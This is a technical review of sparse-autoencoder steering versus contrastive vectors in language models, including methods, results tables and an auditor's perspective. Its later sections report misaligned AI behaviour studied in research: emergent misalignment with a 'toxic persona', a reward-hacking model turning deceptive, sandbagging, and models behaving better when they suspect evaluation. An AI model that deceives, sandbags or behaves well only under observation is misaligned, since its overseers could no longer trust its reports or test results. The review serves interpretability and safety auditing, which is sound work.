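Here $\Delta_j$ is how much higher feature $j$'s average value is on the positive examples than on the negative ones, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and $\Delta e$ is the difference between the two sets' average reconstruction errors. The decoder's constant cancels. Keeping every term gives the same contrastive vector as using no SAE, so the SAE can help only if the researcher changes the weights or leaves out some terms.

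The simplest hybrid keeps only the features with the largest positive and largest negative differences, sets the rest to zero and decodes the result. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses it as a baseline under the name SAE-CAA.

If each property in the earlier benevolence vector has its own feature, with weights of 1 for benevolence, 0.5 for warmth and 0.2 for length, then keeping only the largest difference removes warmth and length. Keeping the two largest retains warmth, because it differs consistently between the two sets and the weights don't distinguish accidental differences from intended ones. The SAE separates warmth from benevolence, but a person still has to decide to remove it.

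### Filtering a vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, introduce a filter called SDCV. They encode the activation at the last token of each example and score every feature by how well it separates the two sets:

$$s_j = \frac{|\Delta_j|}{\sigma_{j,+}^2 + \sigma_{j,-}^2}$$

The denominator adds the feature's variances on the positive and negative examples. They then multiply the values of the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, leave the other features alone, decode, add the error back and compute the difference-in-means of the rebuilt activations. Since only the selected features have changed, the new vector is

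$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in \text{top } k}\Delta_j\, d_j$$

The filter therefore makes the selected features so large that the rest hardly matters, but it removes nothing. With a high $m$, the result is close to SAE-CAA with a different rule for choosing features. This rule divides by a variance, which gives higher scores to features with small values. If one feature's values are a tenth the size of another's but follow the same pattern, its score is ten times higher.

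Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on six targets with 50 prompts each. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each output showed the target, and the table shows how much steering raised the share that did, in percentage points.

| Target | Difference-in-means, Llama 3.1 8B | With SDCV | Difference-in-means, Gemma 2 2B | With SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
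| Preference for immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political text | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The reported improvement of 4 to 16% leaves out the 2-point gain on corrigibility and most of the results for Gemma. Two of the gains were small because there was limited room for improvement. Gemma's text was already left-leaning on 42 of the 50 prompts, so no method could add more than 16 points, and in Llama difference-in-means had already brought corrigibility to 48 of 50. On the other five targets in Gemma, where there was plenty of room for improvement, the filter changed the score by −2 to 4 points.

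Each of the 50 prompts counts for 2 points, so most of the gains in Llama amount to two or three prompts. Luck could explain gains that small if Zhao and colleagues tried all 35 combinations of the filter's $k$ and $m$ in Llama and chose the best one on the same 50 prompts. Luck is a less likely explanation for politics, where the filter raised the number of left-leaning outputs from 40 to 48. But the average rating of the successful outputs fell from 6.05 to 5.44. If that is the judge's rating of political leaning, on which 5 is neutral and 10 is fully left-leaning, the extra successes were only mildly left-leaning.

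Reading an SDCV vector feature by feature is possible in principle but often impractical. The researchers tried values of $k$ up to 50,000 and don't list the selected features, and the new vector still contains the original one.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) instead uses the features' written explanations to identify irrelevant ones, subtracts those from the difference-in-means vector, and adds features whose explanations match the target. This could remove warmth from the benevolence vector, which SDCV's score might not do. But the vector then depends on the explanations, and the AXBENCH results suggest these are often wrong about what a feature does.

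### Training a vector inside a few features

He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, use the labelled examples twice, first to choose features and then to train a vector that can use no others. They rank features by the variance between the two classes divided by the variance within them, and keep the top 128. Fifty linear classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, then determine which of the 128 matter most. The starting vector is the difference in average feature values, restricted to those features and scaled to length 1. Training adjusts it to reduce a loss whose main part is

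$$\lVert z'-\mu^+\rVert^2 - \lVert z'-\mu^-\rVert^2$$

where $z'$ is the list of feature values after the edit and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the class averages. Expanding the squares leaves $-2\,z'\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)$ plus a constant, so this part only rewards movement along the difference in means, without limit. Anything that the training learns beyond that must come from the other two parts, a penalty on large weights and a language-modelling loss meant to keep the text fluent.

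Of the tests run on these hybrids, their political test comes closest to targeting a value. They used TwinViews-13k, which pairs left- and right-leaning statements on the same issues, so the topic largely cancels out. They steered three base models from left to right, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each output leaned right. The table gives the percentage that did, for their method and the two strongest baselines. Inference-time intervention shifts the outputs of individual attention heads along directions that a probe finds.

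| Model | Contrastive activation addition | Inference-time intervention | SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 45.2 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | 42.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.3 | 33.8 | 55.0 |

The hybrid leads contrastive activation addition by 16 to 17 points in all three models, a far steadier margin than SDCV's. It also slightly increased the variety of the model's vocabulary, while both baselines reduced it. However, variety is a weak measure of whether text is coherent or accurate. On film reviews from a new source, the sentiment vector raised the share of positive outputs from 20% to 38%, but also raised the share of incoherent or irrelevant ones from 17% to 29%. He and colleagues didn't run this transfer test for politics.

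Their examples also raise the question of what the judge counted. Given a statement in favour of progressive taxes, the steered Llama model wrote a news item about a Republican who wanted to abolish Arizona's income tax, but the item didn't argue for his position. The model did change stance when given a statement in favour of unions, writing that strikes had harmed small businesses.

Because this vector is built from labelled features, a reader can see which ones it turns up or down. In Llama, the largest weight turns down a feature labelled as references to colonisation. In the larger Gemma model, the vector strongly turns down features for racial injustice, slavery and critiques of capitalism. Part of the rightward shift may therefore come from steering away from subjects that left-leaning writers raise more often. Other weights, such as those on features for fitness and medical research,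 are harder to explain.

In a further test on sentiment in Llama, the untrained starting vector produced the target in 13.7% of outputs, against 12.3% without steering and 63.2% after training. This suggests that nearly all of the effect comes from training, unless the untrained vector was too weak. It has length 1, while the ten largest published weights of the trained vector alone give it a length of more than 9, so He and colleagues would have needed a higher multiplier to make up for the difference. Training without the language-modelling loss reached only 28.6% and made 43.3% of the outputs incoherent, so that loss improved steering as well as fluency. If the researchers computed it on positive texts, it would also have trained the vector to make the model produce such texts, which could explain the improvement.

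### Five trait vectors and one kind of behaviour

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, applied the idea to an agent, a model that can call tools. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on any token. Yap trained nine SAEs on it and wrote 1,520 pairs of prompts that should bring out more or less of five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, boldness) and deference. For each trait, a linear probe learned to separate the two kinds of prompt from the SAE's feature values. Decoding the probe's weights gives the steering vector:

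$$v = \sum_j w_j\, d_j$$

The weights $w_j$ replace the differences $\Delta_j$ in the ordinary vector. The sum also avoids a limitation of Yap's SAEs. They keep only the 64 to 128 strongest features on each token, so turning up any other feature may have no effect.

Across 50 test scenarios, 78% of the unsteered model's tool calls were requests for help from the user. Adding the autonomy vector at strength 2 cut those requests from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls, such as running code or searching the web, from 0.30 to 2.10. At strength 5, the model made no tool calls.

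Yap then measured each vector's effect on every trait. The table gives effect sizes, meaning the change divided by the typical spread between scenarios.

| Vector added | Never asks the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that run code or write files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
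| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model ask less and act more. Even the deference vector made it defer less, and the persistence vector made it give up sooner. Yap concludes that the five traits reduce to one "agency axis", running from deferring to the user to acting independently. Yet the two vectors from the same layer, for tool use and risk calibration, were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.065. If Yap is right, steering in different directions affects the same decision about whether to ask or act, and no SAE can prevent that by separating the directions.

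The measurements exaggerate the pattern, though. Yap scores deference as the exact opposite of the first column, so those two traits must move together. An agent that calls no tools also never asks the user, so it gets a perfect score for autonomy. This probably explains the two highest values, since the persistence and risk vectors mainly suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions. The evidence for a shared axis is stronger for the other three vectors, which clearly increased other tool calls. The kinds of calls still differed, since 88% of those after the tool-use edit were web searches, while those after the autonomy edit were split almost evenly between searching and running code. Yap also reports no test with random vectors, and some of these edits were many times larger than a typical activation, so any edit of that size might have stopped the model from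 asking.

The vectors are fairly concentrated. In the autonomy vector, 48 of the 16,384 features account for half of the squared length. Yap didn't establish what those features represent, so they can't yet be used to interpret the vector. Yap compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, and acknowledges that difference-in-means might have done just as well.

### Measuring what a vector does

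Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, put the SAE at the other end of the process. Instead of supplying the vector's ingredients, it measures the vector's results. Their method, SAE-TS, has four steps:

1. Add a vector $x$ to the model's activations and generate many short texts. Do the same without the vector.
2. Run both sets of texts through the unsteered model, encode the activations with the SAE and average each feature's value. The difference between the two averages, $y$, is the vector's effect.
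3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors and fit a linear rule, $\hat y = xM + b$, that predicts the effect of any vector.
4. To raise feature $j$, take the column of $M$ for that feature, $M_j$, and subtract a correction:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

A single feature can mislead because the text that activates it may differ from the text it makes the model write. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Turning it up makes the model write the digits of years, which usually come next, rather than write about months.

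The formula doesn't explicitly hold other features constant. Chalnev and colleagues tried solving for a vector that would raise one feature and leave the rest unchanged, but it scored 0.12, compared with 0.36 for the formula. They attribute the formula's success to how they chose strengths. They made each training vector as strong as possible without raising the model's prediction error by more than a fixed amount. A direction with many side effects therefore got a low strength and showed a small effect on feature $j$, so $M_j$ already points less toward such directions. The judge rated text as more coherent with the correction term, although the researchers suspect this may be partly because the term adds proper nouns.

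"Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features" compares the methods on nine targets, multiplying a judge's score for the target by its score for coherence. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.360 for SAE-TS, 0.217 for difference-in-means and 0.129 for the decoder direction of a single feature. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.338, 0.253 and 0.218. In that larger model, SAE-TS scored clearly higher than difference-in-means on London, weddings, French and praise, but lower on love, Christianity, conspiracy and wanting to die, and the two nearly tied on anger. Several of the targets on which SAE-TS scored lower are closer to an attitude or a feeling than London is. None of the nine is a value that the model has to weigh against another.

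Researchers can see which features an SAE-TS vector raises in the text, which is arguably more useful than knowing which features make up the vector. They can't easily see the latter, because the vector isn't a combination of a few features. The method also needs the SAE to have a feature for the target. The SAE for the larger model had none for London alone, so the researchers combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

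### Editing only where a feature is active

*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) steers without a fixed vector. Its goal is preference alignment, which means getting the model to write the kind of reply that people prefer. It uses one SAE at an early layer for the prompt and another at a later layer for the reply. From pairs of preferred and rejected replies, it builds a table that records, for each prompt feature, which reply features are active more often in the preferred reply and which in the rejected one.

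For each new prompt, the method takes the prompt's 32 most frequently active features, adds up their rows of the table, and selects the 16 reply features most associated with rejected answers. At each token, it lowers any of those 16 that are active by a fifth of the largest feature value on that token, stopping at zero.

The table shows average scores on MT-Bench, in which a judge rates answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The contrastive direction and the fixed set of features come from the same kind of preference data. Fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model's weights on the preference pairs.

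| Model | No edit | Contrastive direction | Fixed set of features | DSPA | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.32 | 3.49 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 4.36 | 4.33 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 4.48 | 3.24 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

DSPA beat the contrastive direction by 0.07, 0.66 and 0.38 points. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, it did worse than no edit in the larger Gemma model. Editing the same features for every prompt was harmful in all three models, and Wedgwood and colleagues take this as evidence that the features should be chosen for each prompt. However, on the first round of MT-Bench questions, every feature that DSPA lowered in the larger Gemma model came from a pool of 50. The prompt therefore seems to matter less than the method's design implies, and more of the benefit may come from leaving inactive features alone or from making a weaker edit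 than the fixed-set version did.

Readers can follow DSPA's log of edits token by token and see that the method changes conversational style more than values. GPT-5 mini sorted the 50 features that DSPA most tends to lower, and 34 concerned the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings. Only 5 concerned subject matter, compared with 18 in a random sample of 50. The labels are unreliable, though. The one clearly safety-related feature is labeled as questions about illegal or harmful activities, but its label was about hedging and confusion before Wedgwood and colleagues trained the SAE further on conversations.

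A method that edits only active features could tone down a value the model is already expressing, but it also couldn't introduce one that is absent. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, found a similar limit with topics in the small model GPT-2. When they amplified medical features only where these were already active, a classifier recognised 7% of the outputs as medical, compared with 6% without steering. When they added to the features everywhere, it recognised 97%, although much of their steered text was a string of topical words.

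### How much of the gain comes from the SAE?

Most of these methods start from labelled examples, so an improvement may come from the labels, from what the method does with them or from the SAE. SDCV comes closest to isolating the SAE's contribution, because both versions of the vector use the same examples and the same subtraction. The SAE's contribution, averaged over the six targets, was about 7 percentage points in Llama and 1 in Gemma, without adjusting for the extra tuning.

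SAE-SSV has the larger and steadier lead, but it combines an SAE with training, and none of its baselines trains a vector on the model's output without an SAE. AXBENCH tested two methods that do. Using the same examples as difference-in-means, ReFT-r1 more than doubled its score, while the other method scored close to zero. Training alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one He and colleagues found. To measure how much the SAE contributes, someone would have to run the same training, with the same losses, directly on the activations.

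DSPA's comparison has a similar problem. The contrastive direction was applied at every token, so the result mixes the effect of using features with the effect of editing selectively. A contrastive vector could also be applied selectively, for example only where the activation already points some distance along it.

SAE-TS needs no examples of the target, so labels can't explain its gain. It outperforms a single feature from the same kind of SAE, which shows that most of the improvement comes from fitting a vector to its measured effects. The SAE provides these measurements, which could also be useful for values. For example, a researcher could check whether a benevolence vector also raises universalism in the model's text. But this requires features that track the values themselves and not only the words associated with them.

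## Can an auditor tell what each kind of edit does?

An auditor can check exactly what either edit adds to a model's activations, but she can't reliably predict from either method's records how the model's answers will change. Steering with a feature can have effects that don't match its label. She can read the examples used to build a contrastive vector, but they don't reliably show how it will affect the model. Features help an auditor most when she doesn't yet know what to look for.

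### What each method leaves on record

Suppose a company has edited its assistant to give more weight to benevolence, and an outside auditor has to assess the edit. She wants to know what the company changed, predict the effects, notice any unintended ones, and reproduce the edit.

The record of a clamped feature fits on one line, which lists the model, the SAE, the feature's number and label, the clamp value and the tokens edited. The record of a contrastive vector contains the vector itself, which is several thousand numbers, plus the layer, the strength and the tokens edited. Ideally it also includes the example pairs the company used to compute the vector. An auditor who has the model and, for a feature, the SAE can repeat the edit exactly from either record.

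The record also has to show what the steering strength multiplies. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. In their main text, the steering coefficient multiplies the feature's existing output, so the edit does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. In their appendix, it multiplies the feature's vector, which changes every token. An auditor who had only the feature number and "coefficient 2" couldn't tell which edit to run.

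The vector's main advantage in an audit is that the auditor can read the example pairs used to build it. For the hypothetical benevolence vector, the positive examples had a warm tone more often than the negative ones, so she can predict that the edit will probably make the model warmer as well as more benevolent. She can't read through the data behind a feature in the same way, because billions of tokens shaped its direction. She has to rely on the feature's label and the texts that activate it most strongly, and her predictions are only as good as that evidence.

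### How well labels predict effects

Researchers usually check a feature's label by turning the feature up at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this checks only one cell of a larger grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction that changes the activation by the same amount. They filled in the grid for three small instruction-tuned models, with the most detail for Qwen3 1.7B.

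In Qwen, they found a feature that was most active on text like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but" and labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each while adding the feature's decoder direction at five strengths. For scale, an activation at that layer has a length of about 1,600.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
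|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

At strength 500, the model mostly stopped disclaiming and described itself as deep in contemplation. If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should have produced at least as many disclaimers as before. Much of the text was damaged, and only 12 of the 96 answers had a varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The result shows that the label was wrong about the effect, but it is weaker evidence that the feature has a second coherent meaning.

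When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, the text was cleaner, with nearly 90% of answers intact. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. An auditor could have predicted fewer disclaimers from the feature's label, but not the shift to "we". Most answers still contained a disclaimer, so the "we" voice seems to have appeared alongside disclaimers more often than it replaced them.

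Nobody knows how common such surprises are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen features most associated with the model's introspective style and found one other candidate, which they rejected after reading the outputs. Their screening rule also missed the disclaimer feature. They think they found no more cases because Qwen's text breaks down at the strengths needed to change its style, so they don't estimate a rate.

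The grid also showed damage that did not appear in tests of single features. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features at strength 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Subtracting all three at once sometimes produced recipes with the right layout but codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, and in none of 360 with five other trios of features of the same combined length.

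This is partly because three features together make a bigger edit. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a single feature at twice the strength, which changed the activation about as much as the trio did, 1 of 90 answers contained such codes. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching the size of the edits removed most of the difference, leaving damage in 20.8% of answers for the trio and 12.5% for the single feature. An auditor should therefore test the whole edit a company uses, because testing its parts separately can miss the harm. This applies to any hybrid method that changes many features.

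The size of an edit alone doesn't predict its harm either. Random directions changed Qwen's activations as much as the trio did, but produced the codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers. They still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so they are useful for comparison but not harmless.

An auditor also needs a good test for damaged text. Many steering studies check for endless repetition of a word or for very short answers. In some of the Qwen experiments, this check flagged no answers, although vocabulary variety had fallen to about a third of normal. The model was repeating whole phrases, which the check doesn't count as repetition.

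### Repeating Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 features and with labels that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote. They reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as test sentences became more related to coffee. Steering with this feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also steered as their labels suggest.

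Other labels were wrong. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral by writing about a casket instead of a coffin. An auditor could have predicted this effect by checking which tokens activate the feature rather than relying on its label. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens, so its label can't describe most of what activates it.

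Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each one, the researchers chose ten terms that should activate it most. Only two of the five features were more active on their own list than the other four were. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but steered the model differently. A record that gives a feature's label without its layer and number therefore doesn't identify the edit.

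Some of the steering failures are less convincing because the published examples are short completions from a single random seed. In one, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and produced tennis only at 2. Almost any small edit can change which word a model picks, so the switch to soccer may have been chance. Repeated samples would show whether the feature makes soccer more likely.

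Ronge and colleagues present selected examples and don't estimate how many labels are wrong. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use features where safety matters. Their argument is strong against trusting untested labels, but weaker against features tested on the model and in the range where they will be used.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

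An auditor might train her own SAE to check whether a company's feature is a real part of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how well this would work in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

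Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses features that another would find.

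How much the features of different SAEs overlap depends on the design. SAEs that use the older ReLU rule and penalise the sum of activation values agreed more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement when they used smaller SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features likely to reappear in another SAE carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Different SAEs can also divide up the same small group of dimensions in different ways.

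A feature's absence from a second SAE doesn't prove that the edit was arbitrary, because the second SAE may represent the same content as a mixture of several features. Such differences between SAEs don't affect reproduction, since the auditor can use the company's SAE, but they weaken the claim that a feature is a natural unit of the model. A contrastive vector has no random starting point, so the same examples always give the same vector, though different examples for the same value may give a different one.

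Benchmarks for comparing SAEs don't settle which SAE an auditor should trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of SAEBench's tests measure something close to what an auditor needs. One checks whether removing features for one category, such as a profession, damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for related categories. The other checks whether removing features can correct a classifier that has learned a spurious link, for example between doctors and men.

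At some settings, both tests gave SAEs worse scores as training went on, which makes little sense if the tests measure quality. Chanin recommends against using either. The other tests were more reliable, but most couldn't distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points, and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, which doesn't show whether a feature has a clean effect.

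### Reading a vector through an SAE

Running a contrastive vector through an SAE's encoder and listing the active features gives an auditor a misleading picture of the vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains why, using a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B built from 340 pairs.

The first problem is the constant that the encoder adds to each reading. All activations at a layer share a large common part, $m$, whatever the text. During training, the SAE learns a constant $b_f$ for each feature that roughly cancels this part, so that $w_f\cdot m + b_f$ is close to zero. A contrastive vector is a difference between two averages that both contain $m$, so subtracting them removes $m$. The encoder still adds the constant:

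$$\pi_f = w_f\cdot v + b_f$$

Suppose the common part contributes −86 to a feature's reading, and the encoder adds a constant 86 to cancel it. If the positive examples raise the reading by 3 and the negative ones by 1, the vector's real contribution is 2. But subtracting the negative examples from the positive ones removes the common part, so the encoder gives 2 + 86 = 88. Making the vector ten times longer doesn't restore the common part, and the encoder gives 20 + 86 = 106, which is still mostly the constant.

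Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector made entirely of zeros, which should contain no features. Its strongest feature had a value of 89, compared with 95 for the same feature in the corrigibility vector, and four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors. The corrigibility vector's list of top features therefore mostly reflects the encoder's constants, which are the same for any input, and would mislead an auditor who read it as an explanation of corrigibility.

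The second problem is that features can't have negative values, but a contrastive vector can lower a feature as well as raise it. Of the features active on either set of examples, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The encoder sets these to zero, so the list omits about half of what the vector does.

A reduction in one feature can look like an increase in another. One feature was active on the negative examples but not on the positive ones, so the vector pushed strongly against its direction. A second feature has a nearly opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82), so the encoder's output showed the vector increasing that feature, although it was rarely active on either set of examples.

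Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each example with the SAE and then subtracting the feature values. This avoids both problems because the SAE processes only ordinary activations and the differences can be negative. These differences are the weights $\Delta_j$ in the sum that several hybrid methods start from.

Even then, the auditor gets a description of how the examples differ, with an error term that no feature describes and labels that may be wrong. She also needs the examples, and if there are only a few hundred, she can read them herself. The SAE is more useful when there are many thousands of examples or when they differ in ways that readers tend to miss. To find out what the vector does, she has to steer with it and examine the output, as Chalnev and colleagues do by measuring features in the steered text.

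### Finding a direction nobody had named

To build a contrastive vector, a researcher has to decide what to contrast. The case for SAE features is strongest when she doesn't know. The best example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which studies why training a model on narrowly bad answers makes it behave badly in general. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money quickly.

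The researchers looked for the cause of the bad behaviour with an SAE that had 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that best controlled the bad behaviour, and only then read the texts that activate them.

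The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so it was named the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down reduced them in the badly trained models. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas a feature for satire did produce factual errors.

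This approach works better than searching labels because the label comes after the steering test. The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth by activation, and the other nine features the researchers kept ranked between 31st and 573rd. Someone who read only the labels of the few features that rose most would have missed most of the ones that mattered.

The feature also worked as a warning sign. Its average value rose in every misaligned model and perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. It also rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Models trained on more bad data did become misaligned, but the early rise didn't show that the 5% model would itself misbehave. A model that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding problems is a better example of the feature detecting a problem that the main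 test missed. This model also scored zero on that test, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

A contrastive method could also start without a name for the behaviour. A researcher could subtract the original model's average activation from the badly trained model's and use the difference as a vector. She might be able to steer with it, but this single vector would have no description and could mix the toxic persona with sarcasm and the subject of car maintenance. The SAE gave the OpenAI team separate candidates that they could test one by one. They report that this helped them progress faster than simpler methods had, though that is their judgement from experience.

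The team calls the audit relatively straightforward because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could recognise it easily, and the extra training was brief and narrow. In a partial test without that knowledge, they ranked features using only the training data, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they didn't check whether they could tell which of those 100 features cause harm without a way to measure the harm.

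Later work still relies on human judgement at this point. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same comparison and adds a step that cancels changes due only to the subject of the training data. For each subject, the researchers take the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then choose among them by hand, favouring those whose explanations mention things like jailbreaks, deception or a mocking tone. Unreliable labels do the most damage to a search for unknown problems at this step, because a harmful feature could be dropped if its explanation sounds harmless.

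### Features and vectors in laboratory audits

Anthropic has used these tools to investigate its own models before release and has reported the results in system cards, the documents developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. In these audits, Anthropic mostly uses steering to run experiments on the model, not to change how it behaves for users.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training, suppressed those related to evaluation awareness, and measured the effect in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. According to Hua, who discussed the card in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE features related to evaluations had become more active during the later stages of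 training. Anthropic steered along these features, one of which concerned AI safety.

The reasoning behind the experiment is that if a model behaves worse when it no longer represents a situation as a test, some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. This holds only if the suppressed features track that suspicion and little else. If a feature for AI safety also contributes to the model's general caution, suppressing it could make the model less careful for a different reason. Comparing the effect with that of suppressing unrelated features and random directions would help separate the two explanations.

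The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* shows how feature labels can fail to predict a feature's effect. Its author told a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and then tried to restore its abilities by turning up features. Some features with promising labels, such as one about achieving the best performance, had no significant effect at any strength. Some features related to evaluation awareness worked about as well as those for expertise or truthfulness, and better than unrelated ones. The author warns that the steering may only have added noise, and that a model told to underperform is a poor stand-in for one that does so on its own.

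In February 2026, Anthropic reported using SAE features in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also used activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output.

Two months later, the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview combined emotion vectors, SAE features and a method that turns activations into written descriptions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, describes an SAE trained on a snapshot of the model from its later training. This reduces the mismatch that comes from studying an assistant with an SAE trained on a base model. Anthropic identified important features by estimating their influence on the output, instead of relying only on how active they were. The feature labels include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt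 and shame over moral wrongdoing".
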